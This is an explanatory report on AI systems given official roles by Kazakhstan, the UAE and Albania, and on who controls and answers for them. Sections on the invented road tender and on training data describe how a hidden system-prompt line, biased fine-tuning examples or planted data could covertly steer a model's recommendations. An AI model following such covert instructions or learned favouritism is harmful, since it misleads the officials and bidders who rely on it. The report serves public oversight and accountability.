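# Who Controls a Government AI Decision-Maker: Accountability, Training Data and Covert Instruction

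## What is a government AI decision-maker, and who has a hand in its decisions?

A government AI decision-maker is an AI system that makes, or in practice determines, decisions for which a public body is legally responsible, such as awarding a contract, granting a benefit or approving a budget. Public bodies have long used software to apply fixed rules, for instance to calculate a tax bill from an income and a table of rates, and a clerk can check the result by hand. Many newer systems run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. This allows them to summarise a file, answer questions about it or argue for a choice. Their answers do not come from a fixed set of rules, and the official who relies on one usually cannot work it out again by hand.

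Since 2025 three governments have given AI systems official seats or titles. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund put one on its board of directors, the United Arab Emirates made one an adviser to its cabinet, and Albania's prime minister named one a minister. The systems' powers vary a good deal and are hard to judge from their titles.

In an invented example, three firms bid for a town's road repair contract. The rules give up to 50 points for price and up to 50 for the written proposal. A firm's price points are 50 times the lowest bid, divided by its own bid. Firm A bids 3.6 million euros and gets 50 points, Firm B bids 4.0 million and gets 45, and Firm C bids 4.5 million and gets 40. An AI system marks the written proposals and gives them 26, 34 and 30. Firm B comes first with 79 points, against 76 for A and 70 for C, and an official signs the award. Anyone can recompute the price points,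 but B won because it scored eight points more than A on the written proposal, which only the AI system marked. If B had scored only four points more there, it would have lost to A.

### Five degrees of delegation

The town could give the system more or less to do than this.

| Degree | What the system does in the road tender | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Lists the price, timetable and past contracts in each bid | No award |
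| Drafts | Writes an evaluation report for the official to rework | No award |
| Recommends for signature | Scores the bids and puts Firm B forward | No award |
| Decides unless overruled | Awards the contract to Firm B unless the official objects within ten days | Firm B gets the contract |
| Decides alone | Awards the contract to Firm B at once | Firm B gets the contract, and the official had no power to stop it |

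The right-hand column shows the legal divide. An official has to act before a system's recommendation takes effect, but a system's decision takes effect unless an official overrules it. The divide is less firm in practice, because an official who signs every recommendation unread leaves as much to the system as one who never objects.

Even a system that only informs officials has some influence, because somebody or something has to choose what they see first. Writing about Albania, the European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) argued that a system which sorts, ranks and frames material for officials takes countless "micro-decisions" that no politician oversees, even where officials formally decide. So a system at any of the five degrees can fall under the definition above. At the lower degrees, whether it does depends on how often, and on what grounds, officials depart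 from what it gives them.

### What the appointed systems may do

Samruk-Kazyna, the holding company for Kazakhstan's state-owned firms, has $96 billion in assets, according to the country's president, as reported in Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026). Its AI system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), became a board member on 26 September 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of the fund's 2025 report. The fund's launch announcement a few days later, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), described SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

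A vote formally carries more weight than a recommendation, but SKAI has only one vote of eight. If every member votes and a simple majority decides, SKAI's vote can affect the outcome only when the seven humans split four to three, and then it can at most produce a tie.

In practice, SKAI's role looks even more modest. At its first board meeting, in October 2025, it informed the board that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75% from 411 billion a year before, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said at a briefing that each meeting covers three to seven items, and that SKAI gives an opinion on every item and votes in line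 with it. This implies between 18 and 42 votes. On practically all of them SKAI had voted in favour, like the other members, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), so those votes did not change the results. Its opinions may have influenced some of the human members' votes, but a count of votes cannot show that.

SKAI's right to sit on the board is disputed. In January 2026 an association of minority shareholders published a letter from Kazakhstan's financial market regulator, which the Russian news agency TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The regulator cited Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies, under which only a natural person can be a director, and added that the rule binds every such company, state-owned or not. The association opposes the appointment and had also asked the prosecutor general for a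 legal opinion, but the passages it published are hard to read any other way.

The fund nevertheless kept SKAI on the board. In May 2026, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) gave the board's size as eight in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), and Samruk-Kazyna's online *Board of Directors* list has eight names only if SKAI is included. The 2025 report does not count SKAI among the four independent directors, although the launch announcement called it one. An Al Jazeera article of September 2026, available as Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), still described SKAI as a board member with voting rights.

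Later evidence that SKAI remains on the board is weaker. Kazpravda.kz's *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), a press account of the board's session on the first nine months of 2026, does not mention SKAI, though a news item can easily leave a member out. On 1 December 2026 the fund got a new chief executive, and Kemelova reported that the president complained of ineffective boards of directors and ordered a reform package within a month. As far as the public record shows, SKAI still has its seat, contrary to the regulator's reading of the law, and a reorganisation is on the way.

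The fund also uses the name "SKAI" for a company-wide set of AI assistants in seven areas, including procurement, and it plans for AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ*. "Take part" could mean any of the five degrees. The assistants may turn out to matter more than the board seat, because one that ranks suppliers every working day could well shape more outcomes than a director with one vote in eight.

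The UAE's National Artificial Intelligence System has a wider reach but less formal power. In June 2025 Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced that from January 2026 it would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). Trials with the cabinet came first, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*. The system gives an opinion and the members decide, so it falls under "informs" or "recommends".

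The evidence that it took up its seats is limited but consistent. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's undated official page, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of these boards. A 2026 report in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, treats the January rollout as complete.

In April 2026 the government renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*, the council reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies and sends recommendations to the cabinet. The AI system advises both the council and the cabinet, so its analysis can bear on the same proposal twice, first when the council forms its recommendation and again when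 the cabinet considers it.

A separate programme could delegate more than these advisory seats do. The UAE aims to run half of its government sectors and operations with agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) within two years, and in May 2026 the cabinet approved the first federal services to make the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

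Albania's Diella has the grandest title of the three, minister of state for artificial intelligence, but it is designed to make recommendations for a human to sign. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's note *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), Diella is to assist at four stages of a public tender, with a human expert reviewing each recommendation.

### From training data to a signature

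Several groups of people shape a language model before an official sees its output. The developer, the company that trains the model, first assembles the training data by collecting text from the web, books and other sources and deciding what to keep. The people who wrote those texts also influence the result slightly, mostly without knowing it.

Training uses the text to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. The developer's software compares these probabilities with the fragment that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable next time. After a huge number of these corrections, and usually a further round in which people or other models rate its answers, the developer has a base model, a general product that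 a government can adapt. SKAI's base model is Alem LLM, which works in Kazakh. Marabai reported that it came out of a partnership with Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the Chinese AI company 01.ai. Ospanov named Kazakhstan's AI ministry as its owner, but the ministry could own the model without having made all of it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of texts, which changes the model's weights for a particular use. The town could give a contractor its last thousand road tenders, along with the officials' marks, and have the contractor train the base model to mark in the same way. If those officials favoured one local firm, the model may well learn to favour it too.

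The system prompt is a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every request. For the road tender, it might include instructions to mark each proposal out of 50 and to reserve 20 of those points for experience with similar roads. The operator, the public body that configures and uses the system, writes the prompt or has a contractor write it. Rewriting a sentence of the prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights. Bidders will normally never see the prompt.

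With retrieval, a search program fetches documents when a request is made and adds them to the model's input. Here it fetches the tender rules, the three proposals and perhaps a file on each firm's earlier contracts. Whoever maintains the document store and sets up the search influences which files the model receives. The bidders also influence the input, since they wrote the proposals.

Public accounts of SKAI make it hard to tell whether the model was fine-tuned on the fund's documents or retrieves them as needed. The fund stated that SKAI "analyzes" board decisions since 2008; Marabai wrote that it was trained on internal documents; and the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan said the fund had uploaded all board documents from 2008 onward and the system "was trained accordingly". The difference matters because an administrator can quickly delete a mistaken document from a retrieval store, whereas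 removing its effect from the weights usually requires retraining the model.

The model then produces its output fragment by fragment, often with some randomness, so the same proposals can get slightly different marks on a second run. Firm B's margin was three points. Ordinary software extracts the marks, adds the price points and puts a ranking on the official's screen. When the official signs, the output becomes an act of the town.

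The host is the company that owns the machines the system runs on. SKAI runs in what the fund calls a closed loop on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio. According to Profit.kz, the fund's then chief executive told the government that the group uses a quarter of the machine's capacity and rents out the rest to commercial customers, some of them abroad. The developer, contractor, operator and host have all affected the system by the time it produces a ranking, and some of them can keep changing it after delivery.

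### Who steers and who answers

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these conditions must be met, so a town that publishes its scores but ignores every question about them is partly open but not accountable in Bovens's sense.

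In the road tender, the official is an actor and a court can be the forum. If Firm A sues, the official has to explain why B's proposal earned 34 points and A's 26, and the court may annul the award.

Control, by contrast, is the power to determine what the system does. Suppose the contractor who maintains the system prompt adds a line favouring firms with a depot in the town, and only B has one. The contractor has steered the award, but the official must answer for it. The official never saw the line, and under questioning can do little more than repeat the reasons the system generated. The court is therefore questioning the legally responsible person, but it doesn't learn about the preference for firms with a depot.

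The regulator's letter on SKAI raises the same problem. In the passages TASS quoted, being an independent director presupposes professional judgement, personal and fiduciary liability, and freedom from conflicts of interest. SKAI can generate an explanation of its vote, but no court can make it pay damages, and removing it from the board would penalise the people who put it there, if anyone. The government is the obvious candidate to answer for SKAI's votes, because it is the fund's sole shareholder and chooses the directors, and the prime minister chairs the board.

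The fund's rules on conflicts of interest fit SKAI no better. According to Samruk-Kazyna, directors declare their conflicts on taking office and regularly afterwards, and a director with a conflict does not vote on the matter. Kazakhtelecom runs the machines SKAI depends on and is also one of the portfolio companies the board oversees. A human director who relied on Kazakhtelecom to that extent would have a conflict to declare, and it is unclear who would declare it for SKAI. The official case for the appointment is that SKAI reduces the influence of human factors. Although the software has no career or family business interests to protect, the people who can change it may have both.

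One of the president's complaints on 1 December was about the fund's purchasing. The fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance, and 57% of its non-competitive purchases are deals between companies of the group, as Kemelova reported. In Bovens's terms, the fund is both the actor and the forum it answers to. New procurement rules are due by March 2027, and the procurement assistant the fund is building will work under whatever arrangement those rules leave in place.

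## Who built, runs and answers for Albania's AI minister?

Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, began as a help assistant on e-Albania, a government website. The site dates from 2013, according to the anti-corruption research centre U4. About 95% of state services are now available only online, according to 24 Ore's account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. The National Agency for Information Society, known by its Albanian initials as AKSHI, manages e-Albania.

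In January 2025 AKSHI added Diella to e-Albania to help people find services and obtain documents. It began as a text assistant and later gained speech and an animated figure in traditional dress. By September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the government's page on Diella, quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

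The figure has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha. According to the German broadcaster DW, her court filing says that she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a chatbot on e-Albania, and that nobody told her about a minister. She sued the government in April 2026. The government denies misusing her likeness, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

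### From chatbot to cabinet

On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It would "manage and award all public tenders" in which the government hires private companies, according to *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Firstpost reported that Rama said ministries would hand over the power to award contracts to the system "step-by-step". He also promised tenders entirely free of corruption.

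Albania's president appoints the prime minister and the cabinet by decree, and two decrees mention Diella. Radio Nacional's *Sot mblidhet Gjykata Kushtetuese për Diellën* lists the provisions at issue as Article 2 of decree 331, dated 12 September, and a sentence in Article 1 of decree 333, dated 15 September. Both make Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and neither gives the software any power.

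Parliament approved the government on 18 September, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color (2026). During the session, two large screens showed a recorded video in which the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that Rama gave up his own speaking time for the video, saying the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. Opposition deputies banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Because the video was recorded, someone had decided its wording beforehand, and it gave the deputies no evidence of how the system would behave in a tender.

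A few observers quickly noticed the gap between the announcement and the decrees. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril argued in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that, under the constitution, a minister must be a physical person, who is accountable to citizens. Both points came up again a year later in the Constitutional Court.

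### What Diella is supposed to do in a tender

According to the online magazine DESIblitz, Diella is to help draft the terms of reference (the description of the work), set the eligibility criteria and price ceiling, and verify bidders' documents, all subject to human sign-off. In the invented road tender, where Firm B has the only depot in the town, a slanted recommendation could help B at any of these four steps.

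| Task | What the town needs | A recommendation that would help Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | A description of the repairs | Require a surfacing material that only B's plant makes |
| Eligibility criteria | Rules on who may bid | Admit only firms with a depot in the town |
| Price ceiling | The most the town will pay | Set it well above the likely cost, so that B can charge more if it has no rivals |
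| Document check | Proof of insurance, tax payments and experience | Overlook B's expired certificate and reject A's |

None of the four tasks includes marking the proposals or choosing the winner, which makes the role sound safer than it is. If the depot rule is adopted, Firms A and C drop out before anyone reads their proposals, and B wins regardless of its marks. Even an honest evaluator would find nothing wrong with B's bid.

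The system promised in September 2025 was to decide alone, but the four-task role has it draft and recommend. A year after the appointment, there was little sign that it did even that. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports that in May 2026 Rama responded to an impression that Diella had become inactive. He said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had just cleared them without objections, and that the government was ready to start building an electronic procurement system with AI.

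In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders remained unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that the people in charge had only just finished drafting the specifications, as EFE reported. Her account and Rama's differ by some months on when the drafting ended, but both say the system had not yet been built. Kashta's account is more credible than most because her agency would be among the first to know if software had begun to influence tenders, and she had no obvious reason to play the project down.

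On e-Albania, by contrast, Diella has been doing more. On 31 October 2026 Rama presented version 4.0, which can carry out 19 services in response to a single voice command, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. For a pension certificate, the system asks whether it is for use in Albania or abroad, fills in the form from data the state already holds and produces the document, according to UDN's *阿爾巴尼亞AI助理升級 民眾語音申辦服務更輕鬆*. By mid-November it was handling about 20,000 interactions a day, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

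These figures show that people use the service, but they give little evidence of how Diella would perform in procurement. A pension certificate records facts already in a database, and the pensioner will usually notice a mistake. Writing an eligibility rule for a road contract takes judgement, and the firms the rule excludes may never learn why it was included.

### Fine-tuned model or workflows?

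Published accounts don't make clear how much AKSHI changed the model that Diella runs on. DESIblitz wrote that AKSHI developed Diella with Microsoft by fine-tuning a version of OpenAI's GPT. EFE wrote only that AKSHI developed and manages Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, which would also be true if AKSHI left OpenAI's model unchanged and wrote workflows around it. A workflow is a fixed sequence of steps in ordinary code. It might send the model a system prompt with a citizen's question, fetch the right form and display the model's reply. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that Diella is essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name, which sounds closer to workflows than to a specially trained model.

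If AKSHI fine-tuned the model, any bias it picked up from the training examples is in the weights, so an official could not find it by reading the code. An inspector would need the examples, a record of who selected them, and a way to test the finished model.

If AKSHI only wrote workflows, everything it contributed is text and code that a competent inspector could read. But an AKSHI employee or a contractor could add a sentence to the system prompt and remove it the same day, and only a reliable version history would reveal the change. The weights would be entirely OpenAI's work. If the model treated some kinds of bidder worse than others, AKSHI could add instructions to counteract this but could not correct the model itself.

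On either account, OpenAI trained the base model and AKSHI controls the instructions, but neither account necessarily applies to tenders. The name "Diella" covers the 2025 chatbot, version 4.0 and a procurement system that was only a specification in autumn 2026. The government could choose a different model or contractor for procurement.

DW reported that the government had given no details about Diella's training data, code or human supervision. OCCRP found in August 2026 that there was still no clear account of how the system would take in, process and evaluate information about tenders. The published accounts also don't identify who must approve a change to the system, and they name only an institution, AKSHI, as maintaining it day to day. Without these details, an outsider can't determine whether the model has been trained on past Albanian tenders. Such training would matter a great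 deal because prosecutors suspect that officials rigged some of those tenders.

The most specific assurance comes from Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director for AI, who said that "everything is technically logged and monitored," according to DESIblitz. Logs would help, but his remark doesn't cover what they contain, how long AKSHI keeps them or whether anyone outside the agency may read them. If only AKSHI can read them, the agency that configures the system also holds the evidence about it.

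### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, SPAK, accused eight people of manipulating AKSHI's tenders, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. SPAK accuses both of violating equal treatment in tenders and of belonging to a structured criminal group. It suspects them of unlawfully setting criteria to favour certain companies, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

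The prosecutors also allege kickbacks, some in wine boxes filled with cash, and violence against competitors. According to Tirana Times, SPAK's statement described intimidation and coercion that forced rival companies to withdraw their appeals. In August 2025 several people, one in uniform, seized the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe. He later said that they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They released him after he agreed. SPAK suspects that the group that profited from the tenders also organised the kidnapping.

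These remain allegations. In mid-August 2026 IntelliNews, relaying OCCRP, reported that prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. At the end of that month the authorities arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom SPAK regards as one of two key figures, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. Karçanaj, now the former director, must report to the prosecutors twice a month. The authorities have seized assets worth about 40 million euros. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* reported that the investigation was still open in November 2026, and the press accounts of that month mention no indictment or trial.

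The link to Diella is also weaker than some headlines imply. The contracts to develop Diella are not among the tenders SPAK suspects, according to OCCRP, and EFE reported no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. A story that the AI minister itself had been arrested for taking bribes came from a Croatian satirical outlet, as Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?* pointed out. AKSHI, the government and the prime minister's office did not answer OCCRP's questions.

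SPAK's allegations, if true, are relevant because eligibility criteria are one of the four things Diella is supposed to help draft. The case is not evidence that Diella itself is corrupt. But an official who wanted to use a criterion to favour a company could write it into the system's instructions, and it would then appear to be the recommendation of a machine without personal interests. Under the old method, somebody at least had to propose the criterion under their own name.

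The alleged violence points to a different limit, because software that drafts tender documents cannot stop someone from putting a hood over a businessman's head. Even if Diella worked exactly as Rama promised and recommended only fair criteria, a company that lost a tender for some other reason, such as an official ignoring a recommendation, would still depend on its right to appeal.

Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation, told OCCRP that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data, maintain it and verify its results. He said the main question is therefore who controls the data and who guarantees their integrity. Defenders of the project can fairly reply that the accused leaders no longer run AKSHI, and that an agency with a record of rigged tenders, if AKSHI has one, needs better controls more than most. Both points are reasons to let someone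 outside AKSHI inspect the system, but they don't justify trusting it as it stands.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees' two provisions about Diella. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, which only parliament can do. They also argued that Diella lacks the qualities the constitution requires of a minister. In November 2025 the court sent the case to a full hearing, which it held in May 2026. It dismissed the case by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

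The majority considered three ways the case could come before the court and found that none was available. One was abstract review, in which the court compares a rule with the constitution without waiting for a particular dispute. Article 131 allows this for "normative" acts, meaning general rules. The majority held that the provisions about Diella are not normative because they concern one named person, the prime minister, and do not by themselves create any new power or structure, according to Radio Nacional (2026).

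Another was a dispute between constitutional bodies over their powers. The complaint that the president had intruded on the powers of parliament and the cabinet might have qualified as one. But the majority held that a group of deputies can start such a dispute only if it identifies an infringed power of its own, which these deputies had not done.

The last was a review of whether an office-holder is eligible for office, which required the majority to decide what Diella is. It held that the decrees do not appoint Diella to the cabinet or to any constitutional office. The rules on who may be a minister do not apply, it held, because Diella is an AI program and not a natural person with legal capacity and the ability to act independently. The majority also held that Diella is not a ministry, because it has no organisational structure, property or legal liability of its own. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon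 kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes this part of the ruling at length.

The opposition's main complaint was that software cannot be a minister. The court agreed that Diella isn't one, and partly for that reason found no appointment to review. It held that it could not examine the request on the grounds the opposition had put forward. The government kept its decrees but lost the legal basis for claiming that it had made an AI system a minister. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stressed in October that the court had not declared the arrangement constitutional.

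Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to rule on the substance and annul the provisions. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they also rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister is merely a political choice or a matter of image, because in their view it conflicts with the laws on how the cabinet and state administration are organised.

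The dissenters and the majority disagree about whether a title matters when it carries no legal power. The majority has the stronger argument on the text. If the court had struck out the two provisions, the same officials would still have signed the same contracts. But the dissenters have a point about how government works in practice. An official may be slower to reject a recommendation from "the minister" than one from a software package, and a citizen who reads about a minister's decision will look for a minister to complain to. The majority's reasoning leaves the title in public use, and no court has ruled on whether the government may use it.

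Another judge agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. For this judge, it was enough that the provisions are not general rules. The applicants had not asked about disputes over powers or about eligibility, and a court may choose which law applies to a request but may not change what the request is about. The judge warned that by answering questions nobody had asked, the majority may have blocked people from raising them later, because a question that a court has finally decided normally can't be brought again (*res judicata*). This worry is reasonable, though probably limited. If parliament passed a law that gave the procurement system real powers, it would be a new act and should be open to a new challenge.

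### The court's principles for public AI

The majority also set out principles for any use of AI by Albanian public bodies. The central one is that a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" a public power. The constitution and the law create such powers and assign them to bodies and officials. The body or official that holds a power therefore remains responsible for anything an official does with it through an AI system, and cannot use the technology to avoid that responsibility.

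According to Radio Nacional, the court also requires a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where a system's results can affect people's rights or obligations. Institutions must ensure human and institutional oversight, cybersecurity, protection of personal data and safeguards against discrimination and algorithmic bias. It must also be possible to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

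These principles rule out Rama's original plan, proposed in September 2025, to move the award of contracts from the ministries to Diella. Under the court's reasoning, that would transfer public power to a tool that has no legal personality and so cannot receive it. The four-task role, in which a human signs, is compatible with the ruling, at least as written.

It is less certain how far the principles bind anyone. The majority dismissed the case without deciding on its substance, so the outcome did not depend on the principles and the government may treat them as advice. They are also very general. The court asks for human oversight, for example, but an official who signs every recommendation without reading it could claim to provide that. The requirement that somebody be able to suspend the system is more concrete, but it would be a significant check only if a body independent of AKSHI held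 that power. If Albania joins the EU, which it hopes to do by 2030, it would also have to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Who would answer for a bad tender?

The government went ahead with its procurement plans within days of the court publishing its reasons. In mid-November 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and said work on the new system was starting, according to Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that he also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will focus on a range of procurement processes while Diella oversees and administers them. If one system checks the other's work, it matters whether the same people configure both. Rama has not said who will build or run Gjoni.

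The reform also changes who holds legal power over tenders. In May, Rama said that ministers and ministries no longer have any role in tenders because a central purchasing body now runs them, and that more tenders from other agencies would follow. This leaves fewer officials for a company to bribe, but it makes influence over the central body and the software it relies on much more valuable.

Under the court's principles, that body and its officials would answer for a contract even if Diella had recommended the rule that decided it. The decrees make Rama answerable for Diella's functioning, but the wording reported in the press sets no consequence if it functions badly. EFE noted that nobody has named a specific person as legally responsible for the system's decisions.

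Rama has responded to such concerns by saying that losing bidders will be able to check everything. He said in November that the process will not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with doubts will be able to follow it by hand, page by page. This commitment is better than any he made in 2025, but its value will depend on which pages the bidders get to see.

Under the new model, companies will no longer have to collect documents for each bid, because Diella will manage a virtual file on every business. If Firm A's file gave the wrong expiry date for its insurance, the document check could exclude the firm, but the firm would spot the error as soon as it saw the file. An instruction to prefer firms with a depot in the town would instead be in the system prompt, which the government has not promised to show bidders.

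## Which data trained the system, and can a government find out?

A court could order AKSHI to hand over Diella's system prompt, and a bidder's lawyer could read it in an afternoon. A preference that a model learned from its training data is harder to find, because an inspector first has to know which texts shaped the model and who selected them.

### Four bodies of data

Four kinds of data can affect the mark Firm B's proposal gets in the invented road tender. The first is pre-training text, the huge collection from which the base model learns language and general knowledge. The second is preference ratings, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same question. The developer then trains the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The other two are the fine-tuning examples and the documents that a search program retrieves for each request.

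| Data | Who chooses it | Who can inspect it | How it could help Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The developer | Usually only the developer | A newspaper owned by B's parent company has praised B for years |
| Preference ratings | The developer, which hires the raters and writes their guidelines | Usually only the developer | Raters liked polished prose, and B pays a professional writer |
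| Fine-tuning examples | The town or its contractor | The town, if its contract gives it access | Past officials marked B generously |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever maintains the document store | The town, and bidders if it lets them | B's file contains letters of praise, and A's file is out of date |

The town has the most power over the fine-tuning data and the documents the system retrieves. It can require in the contract that it receive every fine-tuning example, and it can store a copy of each retrieved document. The virtual files that Diella is to keep on every Albanian business would be documents of this kind.

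Developers mostly choose pre-training text by writing filters, since nobody can read trillions of words. These filters can involve political judgements. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, explains why its developers filtered Russian-language web pages for state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's position on certain topics, so the pages that remain online over-represent the official view. This is a good reason for a filter, but a government that adopts the model also adopts the developers' choice of which country and which topics to filter.

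### How a model learns past favouritism

Suppose the contractor fine-tunes the model on 1,000 past tenders with three proposals each, and Firm B wrote 500 of the 3,000 proposals. The officials scored B's proposals about six points higher than they would have scored the same work from another firm. Nobody wrote this down, and some of the officials may not have noticed they were doing it.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the recorded mark becomes more probable. B's recorded marks are six points higher than the quality of its proposals justifies, so fine-tuning pushes the model to use whatever distinguishes B's proposals from the others. The firm's name is the easiest clue. If the contractor deletes the names, the model can identify B nearly as well from the depot's address or from a paragraph that B copies into every bid.

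The usual test makes this worse. The contractor keeps some past tenders out of the training data and checks how closely the model's marks for them match the officials' marks. A model that has learned the favouritism will match well, but one that marks B fairly will be six points below the officials' mark on one proposal in six, which adds a point to its average error. So an honest contractor would choose the biased model because it looks more accurate.

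In the road tender, B's proposal got 34 points. Without the six extra points it would have got 28, and Firm A would have won by 76 points to 73 overall. This requires no bad intent from anyone now working for the town, unlike data poisoning, in which somebody plants examples on purpose. The town could detect it by asking outside engineers to re-mark a sample of the old proposals without knowing who wrote them, then comparing their marks with the recorded ones. AKSHI would need to do the same check before fine-tuning a model on any of the tenders that SPAK suspects.

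### What developers must disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training data, and the summary has to be "sufficiently detailed". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. A public body that wants to know whether a model will mark bids fairly can also read the summaries, but the Commission did not design them for that purpose.

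The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The provider ticks a size band for each type of content and states whether it used public datasets, private data, web pages it crawled (collected automatically) itself, users' conversations or synthetic data (text that other models generated). The template has no separate section for preference ratings. It also asks for the top 10% of crawled domain names, but Bertuzzi pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (2025) that it doesn't make clear whether this means 10% overall or 10% for each type of content.

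The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Diella went online in January 2025, so the model it started on counts as older. Unless AKSHI has since switched to a newer model, OpenAI may not have to publish anything about the model Diella uses under this rule until August 2027.

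The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. But the office does not audit the training content, so a false "no" in a summary could go unnoticed unless somebody complains.

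Later in August the office sent its first formal requests, including to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, so he probably saw one of the requests.

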